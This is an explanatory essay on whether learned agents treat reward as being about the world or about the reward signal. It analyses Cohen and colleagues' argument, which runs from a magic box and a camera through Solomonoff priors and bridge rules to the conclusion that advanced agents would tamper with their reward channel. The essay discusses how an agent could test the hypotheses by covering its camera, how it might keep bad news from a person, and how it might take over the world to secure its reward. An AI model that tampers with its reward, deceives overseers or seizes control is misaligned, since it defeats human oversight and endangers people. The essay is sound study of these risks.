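# Do learned agents take their reward to be about the world or about the reward signal?

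## Two explanations of the same rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by scoring what it does. The learner, called an agent, takes actions, observes its surroundings, and receives a number, its reward, at each step. Nobody shows it the right action. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the field's standard textbook, describes the problem in its introduction as discovering by trial which actions bring the most reward, including reward that arrives long after the action that earned it. A robot that collects empty soda cans might get +1 for each can, and a chess program might get +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The makers of ChatGPT applied the same method to a language model by scoring its answers and training it toward answers that score well.

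In each case the number stands for something the designers want, and the agent receives only the number. An agent that can reason about its situation may form an explanation of what makes the number go up, and more than one explanation will be available. The can robot earned its points when cans landed in the bin. Suppose it also earned them whenever a sensor in the bin sent a pulse. While the sensor works, cans and pulses arrive together, so both explanations account for every point. They predict different rewards only when the robot can set off the sensor without a can. Tampering with the sensor is then the best thing to do if pulses earn the points, but pointless if cans do. Researchers in AI safety disagree about which explanation learned agents tend to favour, and some doubt that agents form such explanations at all.

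The *reward signal* is the number that physically reaches the learning algorithm as its reward. A *reward hypothesis* is an agent's explanation of what determines the reward it receives. (Sutton and Barto use the same phrase for a different thesis, that every goal amounts to maximizing a cumulative reward.) One reward hypothesis is the *world-state hypothesis*, that reward depends on some state of the outside world, such as cans in the bin. Another is the *signal hypothesis*, that reward depends on the signal or on the device that delivers it. An agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in a given situation. An agent may also have a *world model*, an internal model of how its surroundings behave and respond to its actions, which lets it weigh a course of action before trying it.

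Textbook theory mostly avoids the ambiguity. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the agent. They reason that reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. This convention works well for posing problems, but the sensors and cables of a physical reward device are in the same world as everything else the agent can act on.

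### The magic box

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an idealized agent that learns about its goal from what it observes, and conclude that it can never tell the message from what the message refers to. Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, began with a thought experiment when he explained the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

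Suppose someone owns a magic box whose screen shows a number between zero and one. The number is how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be, and it is always correct. The owner wants an AI to raise it. A chess program can start with the rules of chess, but nobody has a program for the real world, so the AI has to learn which actions change the number. The owner points a camera at the box, runs character-recognition software on the picture, and gives the AI the resulting digits as its reward.

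The magic box is perfect so that a badly specified reward can't explain the problem. Some well-known failures of reinforcement learning came from rewards that measured the wrong thing, as when a boat in a racing game collected bonus items and never ran the race. Cohen dislikes the usual name for such cases, specification gaming, because it suggests that more careful designers would have avoided the trouble. Even with the magic box, which leaves nothing to specify better, the reward still has to reach the machine by a physical route, as any reward does.

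Cohen names two hypotheses that explain the rewards the agent has received so far. The world-state hypothesis is that reward equals the number the box displays, and the signal hypothesis is that reward equals the number the camera sees. (Cohen calls them the distal and the proximal model, because the first number is farther from the agent's own computation than the second.) Other signal hypotheses are possible, for instance that reward equals the digits sent down the wire after the software has read the picture. An agent convinced of the world-state hypothesis does best by improving the world, since nothing can fool the box, while one convinced of the signal hypothesis does best by controlling whatever is in front of the lens and keeping everyone else away from it.

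### Why past rewards leave the odds unchanged

Bayes' rule shows how far the history of rewards can help. Write $W$ for the world-state hypothesis, $S$ for the signal hypothesis and $D$ for the record of rewards so far. Then

$$\frac{P(W \mid D)}{P(S \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid W)}{P(D \mid S)} \times \frac{P(W)}{P(S)}$$

The prior odds, $P(W)/P(S)$, are how much more weight the agent gave $W$ than $S$ before considering the data. The likelihood ratio, $P(D \mid W)/P(D \mid S)$, compares how probable the observed rewards are under each hypothesis. Multiplying them gives the posterior odds, the agent's relative confidence afterwards. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* states, evidence changes the odds only through the likelihood ratio.

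Now take one step of the agent's history. The box displayed 0.62, the camera saw 0.62, and the agent received 0.62. Both hypotheses gave that reward probability 1, so the likelihood ratio for the step is 1. Faulty software that sometimes garbles digits after the camera has seen them would change nothing, because it would lower both probabilities equally. The ratio for the whole record is the product of the ratios for the steps, and a long string of ones multiplied together is still one:

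$$\frac{P(W \mid D)}{P(S \mid D)} = 1 \times 1 \times \cdots \times 1 \times \frac{P(W)}{P(S)} = \frac{P(W)}{P(S)}$$

An agent that starts with odds of three to one in favour of the world-state hypothesis will still have those odds after a million rewards, because more data of the same kind can't change them. Cohen and colleagues call this a fundamental ambiguity in the data about the agent's goal.

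Philosophers of science call the general problem underdetermination, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives a simple example. If you spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each, you did not buy six oranges, but you may have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. Similarly, the agent's rewards rule out many hypotheses, such as that reward depends on the time of day, but they are consistent with both of these hypotheses.

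The two hypotheses fit equally well only if the reward channel has always worked properly. If glare on the screen once made the camera misread the number, and the agent had some other view of the box, its record already contains a reward that fits the signal hypothesis better. The world-state hypothesis can therefore at best fit the record as well as the signal hypothesis does.

When two explanations fit the rewards equally well, which one a learner favors depends on its *prior*, the weight it gives each hypothesis before it counts the data. An agent that reasons explicitly by Bayes' rule has its prior written into it. A neural network, which learns through many small adjustments to its internal numbers, usually has no explicit list of weights, so the broader term *inductive bias* is used for whatever makes a learner prefer one of several solutions that fit the data equally well. Wilson (2025),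 in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, illustrates this with curve fitting. Suppose a learner has a formula with many powers of $x$ and must fit points that lie on a straight line. Countless wiggly curves also pass through every point, and the formula can represent them. If training adds a penalty that grows with the power of $x$, the learner settles on the straight line. Such preferences can come from priors or from a network's architecture. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) adds other sources, including the optimization algorithm and the training curriculum.

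Tom Mitchell argued in 1980, as *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) recounts, that consistency with the training examples is never enough to pick out one generalization. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a philosophical study of an idealized universal method of prediction, similarly argues that every learning method, including deep neural networks, has to make restrictive assumptions. If an agent with a flawless reward history favors either hypothesis, the cause is how it learns, since the rewards fit both hypotheses.

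### A piece of paper in front of the camera

The two hypotheses disagree about situations that have not yet come up. In Cohen's example, someone slips a piece of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. If the box displays 0.4 and the paper shows 0.9, the world-state hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.4 and the signal hypothesis predicts 0.9. The camera records the number on the paper, so the algorithm receives 0.9 and treats it as reward. The world-state hypothesis gave that outcome probability zero, so its posterior probability is zero, whatever its prior was. If the agent had allowed for occasional errors, the outcome would have had a small probability under that hypothesis, and a few repetitions would have brought the posterior close to zero.

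No version of this experiment could favour the box, because the owner built the machine so that every number reaches the algorithm through the camera. Cohen and colleagues can therefore hold that no observation refutes the idea that the sending of the reward itself satisfied the designers. Cohen considers both hypotheses equally correct as long as the agent never interrupts the channel, so the world-state hypothesis is not an error from the start. The two differ only over interruptions, where the signal hypothesis describes the machine accurately, even if the designers did not mean it as a description of the goal.

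The paper eliminates only hypotheses about things on its far side. It doesn't distinguish "the number the camera sees" from "the number on the wire", and the agent would have to interfere further along to separate them.

### What the argument assumes

An ambiguity does not by itself lead an agent to tamper with anything. Cohen and colleagues reach the conclusion in their title, that advanced agents would intervene in the provision of their own reward, by way of six assumptions, which Cohen sets out in the Hear This Idea interview:

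1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a human would.
2. It is likely to plan rationally under uncertainty, and so to understand what information is worth.
3. The world-state hypothesis does not start out far more probable than the signal hypothesis.
4. Experiments that would separate the two hypotheses cost the agent relatively little.
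5. The agent's range of actions is rich enough that some course of action would let it take over the world, and with it the supply of its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a less capable opponent, here humanity, in any game that it is possible to win.

Assumptions one to four imply that an agent facing the ambiguity will run the experiment and come to believe the signal hypothesis. With assumptions five and six added, that belief leads to catastrophe. Cohen argues that an agent with a long future would go to any length to make its reward slightly more secure, and that humans, who want some of the same energy to grow food, would lose the competition for it.

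Designers can make several of these assumptions fail. Cohen has constructed an agent that violates the second. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards violates the fourth, because an experiment takes up too much of the time it cares about. Sealing the agent in a room with its human operator, and ending its concern for reward when the operator leaves, would probably violate the fifth. For any agent that forms reward hypotheses, the third assumption matters most. Whether such an agent takes its reward to be about the world depends on whether it initially considers the world-state hypothesis far more probable than the signal hypothesis.

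"Far more probable" needs a strong reading. Cohen gives the example of an agent that considers one hypothesis a billion times likelier than the other and cares about only five more rewards. It should not bother to test. A rough calculation shows what happens between that case and an even match. Let $q$ be the probability that the agent gives to the signal hypothesis, $N$ the number of rewards still to come, $g$ the extra reward per step that it could collect if the signal hypothesis were true and it knew this, and $c$ the cost of the test. Leaving aside any discount for distant rewards, the test is worth running when

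$$q \times g \times N > c$$

Suppose an agent has a million rewards to come, a possible gain of 0.1 per step, and a test that sacrifices one unit of reward. If the agent is 99.99% sure of the world-state hypothesis, then $q = 0.0001$ and the test's expected gain is 10 units. That is more than the one unit it loses, so it runs the test. If the odds are a billion to one in favor of the world-state hypothesis, the expected gain is only about 0.0001 units, so the agent doesn't run the test. An agent with a longer future must be more certain of the world-state hypothesis before it will skip the test.

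Cohen grants that such odds exist. For a chess program, "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than the idea that a computer on some planet simulates a chess game and reward arrives when that computer scores the game as a win. The program also has very little room to experiment when all it can do is move pieces such as pawns. In this case the third assumption fails, and the program goes on playing chess. Cohen expects the odds to shift for an agent whose work already requires a detailed understanding of computers and cameras, because the signal hypothesis then adds little *description length*, the number of bits in the shortest program or code that expresses an idea.

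Very lopsided prior odds in favor of the world-state hypothesis can make testing it not worth the trouble, but they can't help it survive the test, because a likelihood of zero defeats any finite prior odds. Cohen concedes that the chess program, too, would learn from the result if its moves ever made the computer's record of a win differ from an actual win. An agent that would never choose to run the test can still get the evidence by accident, for example when a sheet of paper blows in front of the lens.

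### Which hypothesis, whether any, and whether the right one

Arguments about whether AI systems "want reward" often mix up several questions, including whether an agent has any hypothesis about its reward and, if so, which one. An agent may have none, because past rewards may have shaped its policy without leaving any representation of what they were for. Cohen's interviewer compared this to breeding dogs instead of training one with treats. The breeder picks the best performer from each litter and breeds from it, and the resulting dogs do the tricks without ever learning that any selection took place.

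Cohen answers that some tasks demand more than this. An agent that gets fifty attempts at each of a long series of unfamiliar video games has to work out, in its first few attempts at each, what earns points. It must use something it observes as evidence about its goal, and it can interfere with whatever it observes. For narrower agents, Cohen says that "it believes that reward comes from winning at chess" and "it just wants to win at chess" describe the same agent, provided that the agent is convinced. The proviso matters because an agent that believes this strongly but is not convinced would give up the belief after a test like the one with the paper, while an agent that values winning for its own sake would have no reason to change its aim after seeing the same result.

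An agent that holds a world-state hypothesis may not hold the one its designers intended. Suppose an agent in a video game earns reward for reaching a star, and in training the star is always at the right-hand edge of the screen. "Reach the star" and "go right" fit the rewards equally well, and neither is about the reward signal. If the star is then moved to the left, an agent that learned to go right will run in the wrong direction. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which a trained agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training. Cohen sees it as a failure of open-mindedness and expects more advanced agents to avoid it, since they would try the more likely goal, see whether reward followed, and correct themselves. But he notes that an agent can do this only if it continues to see its reward, and he suspects that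 in some goal misgeneralization experiments it does not.

This problem doesn't arise with the magic box, because its display always matches the state of the world. Cohen also considers a more ordinary arrangement, in which a person sits at a computer and enters how satisfied they are. An agent there could take its reward to depend on the person's satisfaction rather than on what they enter, which is a world-state hypothesis. It might still find that the easiest way to keep the person satisfied is to keep bad news from them.

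## The case that the signal hypothesis is no harder to describe

Cohen's third assumption is that the world-state hypothesis does not start out far more probable than the signal hypothesis. Rewards that arrive through a working channel can't support that assumption, so it has to rest on a view about priors. Cohen holds that a good learner gives more weight to simpler hypotheses. If an agent needs about the same amount of code to express each hypothesis, it should find them about equally plausible.

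Everyday reasoning depends on some preference for simplicity. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the example of a watch that reads 1 p.m. It could be one o'clock with the watch right, or three o'clock with the watch two hours slow. The Greek philosopher Epicurus advised keeping every theory that fits the observations, but someone who believed them all equally would get no use from a watch. Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits, favors trusting the watch, but it gives no way to measure simplicity or to decide how much extra belief a simpler explanation deserves.

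### Weight by program length

Ray Solomonoff supplied a measure in the 1960s. Write each hypothesis as a computer program that reads the history so far and outputs probabilities for what comes next. The *Solomonoff prior* gives a hypothesis $h$ the weight

$$w(h) = 2^{-L(h)}$$

where $L(h)$ is its description length in bits. Every hypothesis that a computer can express gets some weight, but each additional bit halves it. Ten extra bits cut the weight to about a thousandth, and thirty cut it to about a billionth. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, use the prior in this form.

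A closely related version assigns weights to strings of data. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, describes a string's weight as roughly the chance that a computer would print the string if its program consisted of random bits. A string gets more weight if a short program prints it, and also if many programs do.

No computer can calculate the Solomonoff prior exactly, so arguments based on it are about an idealized learner. Trained neural networks may favor a different kind of simplicity.

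### The world model and the pointer

A reward hypothesis for an agent in the physical world has two parts. One is the world model, which describes how the surroundings behave. The other is a pointer, the piece of code that picks out, from everything in the model, the quantity that reward equals. A description in this form is a *two-part code*. Suppose the world model takes $M$ bits, the pointer for the world-state hypothesis takes $p_W$ bits, and the pointer for the signal hypothesis takes $p_S$ bits. If both hypotheses use the same world model, their prior odds are

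$$\frac{P(W)}{P(S)} = \frac{2^{-(M+p_W)}}{2^{-(M+p_S)}} = 2^{\,p_S-p_W}$$

The world model cancels, however large it is, and only the difference between the two pointers affects the odds.

If the agent's work already requires it to understand computers and cameras, the two hypotheses can share a world model. This is the central step in Cohen's argument on Hear This Idea. The model then contains both the camera and the box, so a pointer can pick out "what the camera sees" like any other quantity in the model.

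Nobody has to put the signal hypothesis into such an agent. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) discusses AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that plans with a prior of this kind. AIXI considers every hypothesis that a computer can express, including the hypothesis that reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. The paper also describes another agent, which shares a sealed room with a human operator who enters its rewards. One of that agent's hypotheses is that reward is the number the operator enters, and another is that reward is the number stored in the computer's memory. Both can be accurate if nobody has ever tampered with the memory.

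In the 2024 paper, Cohen and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to a system that learns to imitate trusted people. They start with any program that predicts what those people do, and add a clause under which the people switch to maximizing reward after some event that has never happened. If the clause takes $\Delta$ bits, the altered program starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the original's weight. It keeps that share until the event occurs, because until then the two programs make identical predictions. The signal hypothesis keeps its share for the same reason.

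### An example in bits

The bit counts in this table are invented only to show the arithmetic. The general agent works in the physical world and gets its reward from the magic box through the camera, while the chess agent has information only about the game.

| | General agent, world-state | General agent, signal | Chess agent, world-state | Chess agent, signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 12,000 |
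| Pointer | 40 | 45 | 10 | 45 |
| Total bits | 1,000,040 | 1,000,045 | 2,010 | 12,045 |

For the general agent, the signal hypothesis is five bits longer than the world-state hypothesis, so the prior odds against it are $2^5$, or 32 to 1, and its probability is about 3%. With the same million rewards, possible gain and loss from running the test as in the earlier calculation, the test's expected gain is about 3,000 units, so the agent runs it.

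There is also more than one signal hypothesis, since a pointer could refer to any stage of the channel. Four such hypotheses at 45 bits each would together have a probability of about 11%. But there can also be several world-state hypotheses, so counting hypotheses doesn't reliably favor either side.

The chess agent's signal hypothesis, by contrast, has to describe a planet and a computer, which the agent's work doesn't otherwise require. In the table, these add 10,000 bits to the world model. The longer pointer brings the total to 10,035 extra bits, which gives the signal hypothesis a probability of about one in $10^{3021}$. No future the agent could reach would be valuable enough to justify testing the hypothesis.

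Cohen gives the chess agent as an exception to his third assumption, and says the assumption can also hold for an agent in one setting and fail for the same agent in another. Suppose the chess agent also answers email and maintains servers. It now has to model the planet and the computer for its other work, so including them no longer makes the signal hypothesis harder to describe. The two hypotheses then differ only in whether they point to a win or to the computer's record of a win, and that difference may be small. The exception depends on how little the agent has to know, so a general agent that also plays chess would not qualify.

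The example also shows how close the two lengths have to be. Let $\Delta$ now stand for the extra bits in the signal hypothesis, so that its probability $q$ is roughly $2^{-\Delta}$. The earlier condition for running the test, $q \times g \times N > c$, then becomes

$$\Delta < \log_2 \frac{gN}{c}$$

For the general agent, the right-hand side is about 17 bits, and a future a thousand times longer adds only 10 bits. Cohen gives a billion to one as an example of odds that would make a test pointless. Those odds correspond to 30 bits, less than four characters of ordinary text.

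Cohen's argument therefore needs the two pointers to differ in length by a few dozen bits at most. "What the camera sees" and "what the box displays" plausibly take similar amounts of code in a rich world model. It is much harder to be confident that the difference is that small, and nobody has measured such pointers in a real agent.

### Whether the signal is the shorter target

Cohen's argument needs the two hypotheses to be only about equally long, but a stronger claim is that the signal hypothesis is shorter. An agent that learns a world model has to predict its own inputs, and reward is one of them. Its program already contains whatever computes the next input, so a pointer to that computation might add almost no length. A pointer to some state of the outside world also needs a definition of that state.

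Arbital's *Environmental goals* gives the example of designers who want an apricot on a plate and train an agent by rewarding a sensory input that normally occurs when an apricot is there. A goal about the input can be a simple function of numbers the agent already receives, whereas a goal about the fruit must specify what counts as an apricot, whether wax fruit qualifies, and what it means for an apricot to be on the plate.

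The magic box in Cohen's thought experiment hides much of this difference by making the world-state hypothesis easier to describe. The box's display reduces "how good the world is" to a single number in a definite place, so the hypothesis only has to refer to that number. Without the box, it would have to include a definition of a good world or a satisfied person.

If the stronger claim is right, the odds could heavily favor the signal hypothesis. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the pointer to the signal takes 10 bits and the pointer to the world state takes 40. The agent then favors the signal hypothesis by about a billion to one before it has tested anything. If the two hypotheses instead start out roughly equally likely, the agent has to run an experiment to arrive at the signal hypothesis, which depends on Cohen's assumptions that the agent understands the value of information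 and can test cheaply. An agent that starts with a strong preference for the signal will act on it even if it never runs a test.

In support of the stronger claim, Cohen and colleagues observe in the 2024 paper that a utility function that adds up rewards has an extremely short program. That is true, but it doesn't show that a reward hypothesis has a short description. The function takes the reward numbers as given, while the hypothesis has to explain what those numbers depend on, including what would happen to them if someone covered the camera.

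Cohen's reasoning about cameras also applies to apricots. An agent that deals with kitchens will have a concept of fruit in its world model because the concept helps it predict what happens there, and one that deals with people will probably represent whether they are satisfied. A pointer to such a concept could then be short too. The definition needs extra length only if the designers' target doesn't match anything the agent already represents. The agent probably has a concept that matches "apricot", but probably has none for "how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be".

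The claim that describing the signal takes almost no extra bits also leaves out the bits needed to link the program's predicted input to the camera. The predicted input is a number that the program outputs, while the camera is an object inside the modelled world.

### The choice of programming language

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. In Neth's example, a learner has seen a string of ten zeros so far. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones. In a sufficiently odd language, whose basic operations include the switch, the second program is shorter, so a learner that uses that language will expect a one next.

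The standard reply is the *invariance theorem*. A universal machine is a computer that can run any program, given a suitable translator. For any two universal machines $U$ and $V$, and every hypothesis $h$,

$$L_U(h) \le L_V(h) + c_{UV}$$

where $c_{UV}$ is the length of the translator that lets $U$ run programs written for $V$. The constant is the same for all hypotheses. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* describes it as reasonable in size for reasonable machines, so two reasonable languages agree about which hypotheses are vastly more complex than others.

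That is enough to protect the chess exception, if the planet really takes far more code than the translator, but it isn't enough for the general agent, whose odds depended on a difference of five bits. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes that a constant added to description length becomes a constant that multiplies the weight. If the translator takes a thousand bits, the theorem allows the odds between two hypotheses to change by a factor of $2^{1000}$ or more. One reasonable language could therefore favor the display and another the camera.

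For prediction, the choice of language matters less as data accumulate. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that the complexity of a deterministic sequence limits how many wrong predictions a learner with the Solomonoff prior will make, so switching languages changes that limit by at most a constant. This result doesn't help a learner choose between reward hypotheses, because the display and the camera have always shown the same number. Two learners with different languages can come to agree about every reward they receive and still make opposite predictions about what would happen if paper covered the lens. Neth adds that the convergence itself can fail for computable approximations to the prior, which are all a real machine could use.

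The problem is worse for agents that act. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that an unlucky or adversarial choice of machine can make AIXI misbehave drastically, and reported that nobody knew of an invariance theorem for it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* concludes that there can't be one. Researchers have looked for a natural machine to use. One proposal is to accept only machines that have a short translator on some reference machine, but then someone has to choose the reference machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) studies a learner that uses a mixture of many machines. If the mixture includes all the universal ones, the possible priors are the same as before, so this doesn't give a neutral starting point either.

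This objection undermines confident claims on both sides, because anyone who calls the signal hypothesis simpler, or expects the world-state hypothesis to win by a wide margin, has to say which description language they are using. Cohen's claim of rough parity holds up somewhat better, since the world model adds the same length to both hypotheses in any language where they build on the same one. The pointers can still differ in length, depending on which quantities the particular agent's world model makes easy to pick out, and simplicity in the abstract can't determine that.

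### Programs without labels

The two-part code also assumes that a program divides neatly into a world model and a pointer. The shortest program that predicts an agent's rewards need not have that structure, and no part of it need be labeled "camera" or anything similar. In the 2021 paper, Cohen and colleagues treat the agent's models as black boxes because a model can predict well without containing a representation of the world that a person would recognize.

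They therefore define separately what it takes for a program to model something real. A program models a feature of the world with its reward output if, for every possible sequence of actions, the rewards it outputs have the same probabilities as the feature would have in reality. So a program models the box's display only if its predicted rewards match the display in every situation the agent could bring about, including when the agent covers the lens.

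The label thus depends on many predictions about things the agent has never done. Some programs follow the display in all of these cases and some follow the camera in all of them, but others follow the display when paper covers the lens and the camera when someone unplugs the box. Still others match nothing a person would name. Comparing only the programs that always follow the display with those that always follow the camera leaves out the rest, some of which may be short.

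The omission weakens the stronger claim more than Cohen's. If the shortest program is a mixture, the signal hypothesis is not the simplest explanation. But an agent that experiments will discard any program whose predictions fail, and the programs that survive repeated tests are those that correctly predict the number reaching the algorithm. Cohen's argument requires some such program to start with enough weight for the agent to consider it.

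### Occam's razor and human preferences

A similar dispute concerns whether simplicity can reveal what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person's behavior into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. Observers see only the actions, and many pairs of planner and reward function produce the same actions. The planner might ignore the reward function and carry out the observed behavior, in which case the person wants nothing. Or it might greedily maximize a reward for doing exactly what the person does. A short piece of code converts any pair that fits the behavior into either of these degenerate pairs, so neither is more than slightly longer to describe than the shortest pair that fits.

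Armstrong and Mindermann also reverse the sign of both the planner and the reward function. A planner that reliably picks the worst option for the opposite reward function behaves exactly like the person. The reversal takes very little code, so we can't use a simplicity prior to tell a person's reward function from its negative.

The same technique supports rough parity between reward hypotheses. If a short edit turns the program for the world-state hypothesis into the program for the signal hypothesis, and another short edit turns it back, their lengths can't differ by more than the length of the longer edit. This doesn't show which program is shorter, or that the difference is negligible. Armstrong and Mindermann call two pairs comparable in complexity if their lengths differ by at most some constant that seems intuitively low. A difference of 100 bits may seem low for programs a million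 bits long, but it means odds of about $10^{30}$ to one. An agent with those odds would skip Cohen's test under almost any circumstances. Comparable complexity in this sense therefore doesn't guarantee comparable plausibility, which is what Cohen's assumption is about.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the account of a person that other people would endorse as reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. It has to include details of human bias, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People disagree about which choices are rational, and nobody has found a simple way to separate what people want from the mistakes they make.

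One reply is that these points show only that the reasonable account is complex, not that there is a shorter way to generate the same behavior. If human behavior comes from something like goals and a flawed planner, the reasonable account might be the shortest. According to this reply, the same reasoning would also count against physics, because one could always put the whole history of the universe into the initial conditions and have the laws do nothing. This is a good objection to the argument from complexity, but it doesn't affect the sign reversal, which doesn't depend on how complex the reasonable account is.

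The stronger claim about the signal is open to the same objection. A complicated target doesn't by itself count against a hypothesis. Human satisfaction is complicated, but an agent that works with people may need a model of it anyway, and then the hypothesis is longer only by a pointer to that model.

The two disputes differ in a way that favors Cohen, because the agent can test the rival hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, and their rival accounts still fit equally well, so observing more behavior could not decide between them. Cohen's agent can put a sheet of paper in front of the camera and learn whether its reward depends on the display or on what the camera sees. The signal hypothesis therefore only needs to be simple enough that the agent considers it probable enough to test.

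## What it costs to find the signal inside a world model

Cohen's argument treats "what the camera sees" and "what the box displays" as about equally easy to pick out of the agent's world model. The main objection is that what the camera sees is much harder to pick out. A physicist's description of the world has no viewpoint, like a street map without a "you are here" sticker. It describes every camera and memory chip in the same terms and doesn't mark which chip holds this agent's reward.

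Philosophers call the missing facts *indexical information*, meaning facts about who, where or when one is, which people express with words such as "I", "here" and "now". For an agent, these facts are supplied by a *bridge rule*, the part of a hypothesis that specifies which place in the modeled world corresponds to the agent's own inputs. According to the objection, the signal hypothesis needs a bridge rule and the world-state hypothesis doesn't, because "the number on the box" refers to an object anyone could describe. The bits in the bridge rule would then count against the signal hypothesis alone.

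### The length of an address

Singling out one of $K$ similar things takes $\log_2 K$ bits, because each yes-or-no answer can halve the list of candidates. One server among 1,024 identical ones takes 10 bits, and one phone among a billion takes about 30. If the right device has a distinguishing feature, such as being the only server with a camera attached, a short description can identify it instead.

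Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, estimated how many bits it takes to locate a human observer inside a model of the universe. He wanted to compare theories of the whole universe, some of which contain far too much. For example, a very short program can print the counting numbers in binary, one after another (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on). The resulting string contains every finite pattern of bits, including a complete record of our universe. But nobody can predict anything from the string without knowing where our universe is in it, and stating that position takes about as many bits as writing out the record.

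Hutter therefore adds a second program, which extracts one observer's experience from the universe that the first program generates. He prefers the pair with the smallest total length. To avoid arguments about human perception, he uses a video camera as the observer. The second program has to specify where the camera is, how it is oriented and what it can detect.

Hutter estimates that it takes about 75 bits to pick out the Sun from all the stars that have ever existed, 3 bits for Earth among eight planets, and 33 bits for one person among seven billion, for a total of 111 bits. He considers such amounts tiny, and they are tiny compared with a theory of physics. He guesses that a program to simulate the known laws would take about 20,000 bytes, or 160,000 bits, though the shortest one might be a tenth of that.

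However, 111 bits is a lot compared with the margin in Cohen's argument. For the general agent in the earlier example, the test stops being worth running once the signal hypothesis is about 17 bits longer than its rival. An extra 111 bits would make the odds against the signal hypothesis more than $10^{33}$ to one, and Cohen's third assumption would fail for almost any agent.

The address is also only part of a bridge rule. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, described the rest in *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2022). Physics describes fields and particles, but the agent receives pixels, so the rule must also translate between them, and that translation is much messier than the equations of physics. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel (2021) think a bridge rule probably takes more bits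 than the laws of physics. If Hutter's guesses are roughly right, that would be many thousands of bits.

### Why both hypotheses need a bridge rule

The objection is mistaken about the world-state hypothesis. An agent that wants to raise the number on the box has to read that number through its camera. Rob Bensinger's *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* argues that an agent with perceptions and beliefs but no bridge between them would collect data only to throw it away. Without a bridge rule, an agent convinced of the world-state hypothesis could not tell from its pictures whether its last action had helped. As Kosoy and Appel point out, the agent also needs a rule for the other direction, from the commands it sends to the movements of its arm.

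Let $B$ be the length of the bridge rule, and let $M$, $p_W$ and $p_S$ be the lengths of the world model and the two pointers, as before. Then

$$L(W) = M + B + p_W, \qquad L(S) = M + B + p_S$$

and the prior odds are still $2^{\,p_S-p_W}$. The bridge rule cancels just as the world model did, whether it takes 111 bits or 100,000.

Experience also settles the bridge rule in a way it can't settle the choice of pointer. A bridge rule that picks out the wrong camera predicts the wrong pictures, so a short stretch of video eliminates it. By the time the agent is competent, every reward hypothesis it still takes seriously will include roughly the right bridge rule.

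Kosoy and Appel discuss a related defense of bridge rules, which is that an ideal learner with the Solomonoff prior needs only about a kilobyte's worth of mistakes to match any thousand-bit predictor. They reply that practical learners can need far more data. For instance, an agent guessing an $n$-digit password learns almost nothing from a wrong guess, so its learning time grows exponentially with $n$. This is a reason to expect real agents to learn bridge rules slowly, but it applies equally under both reward hypotheses.

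Sharing a bridge rule may even shorten the signal hypothesis. Once the rule has located the agent's camera, "what this camera sees" refers to something the hypothesis already contains, and "the cable that leaves this camera" needs only a little more description. The world-state hypothesis can also use the camera to give a short description, such as "the box in front of this camera." But it still has to describe a box, so the signal hypothesis might be slightly shorter.

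In Hutter's formal setup, the agent doesn't have to search for its reward. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, describes each observation in that setup as a pair, one part of which is the reward, so the reward can be identified by its position. But this identifies only a number among the agent's inputs. The agent would still need the bridge rule to connect that number to a physical device it could tamper with.

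### When the cost doesn't cancel

The cancellation depends on the world model already including the agent's hardware, which it may not. A bridge rule can be just a viewpoint, a position and direction from which the model draws the scene, with no camera there. A hypothesis about the memory chip then has to add the sensor, the cable and the chip to the model, while a hypothesis about the box doesn't. Cohen's chess program is an extreme case, because its model leaves out the whole planet.

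Soares gives an example of what an agent would overlook if it modeled itself as separate from its environment. A box contains ten prizes and lets each agent take one. An agent could get all ten by cracking the box open, but this requires a very long computation, and the box destroys the prizes if its thermometer detects too much heat from the agent. An agent that models itself as separate can't represent that its own thinking warms the box. For the same reason, it can't represent that it could overwrite the memory cell that holds its reward.

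Idealized learners have this limitation built in. Soares considers a version of Solomonoff's method that only allows environments that run at most $t$ computing steps per turn. The learner itself takes more than $t$ steps per turn, so it gives zero probability to every world that contains it. Real agents could get around this with a rough model of their own hardware. That is enough for tampering, because an agent can know that a memory chip can be overwritten without simulating the chip in full.

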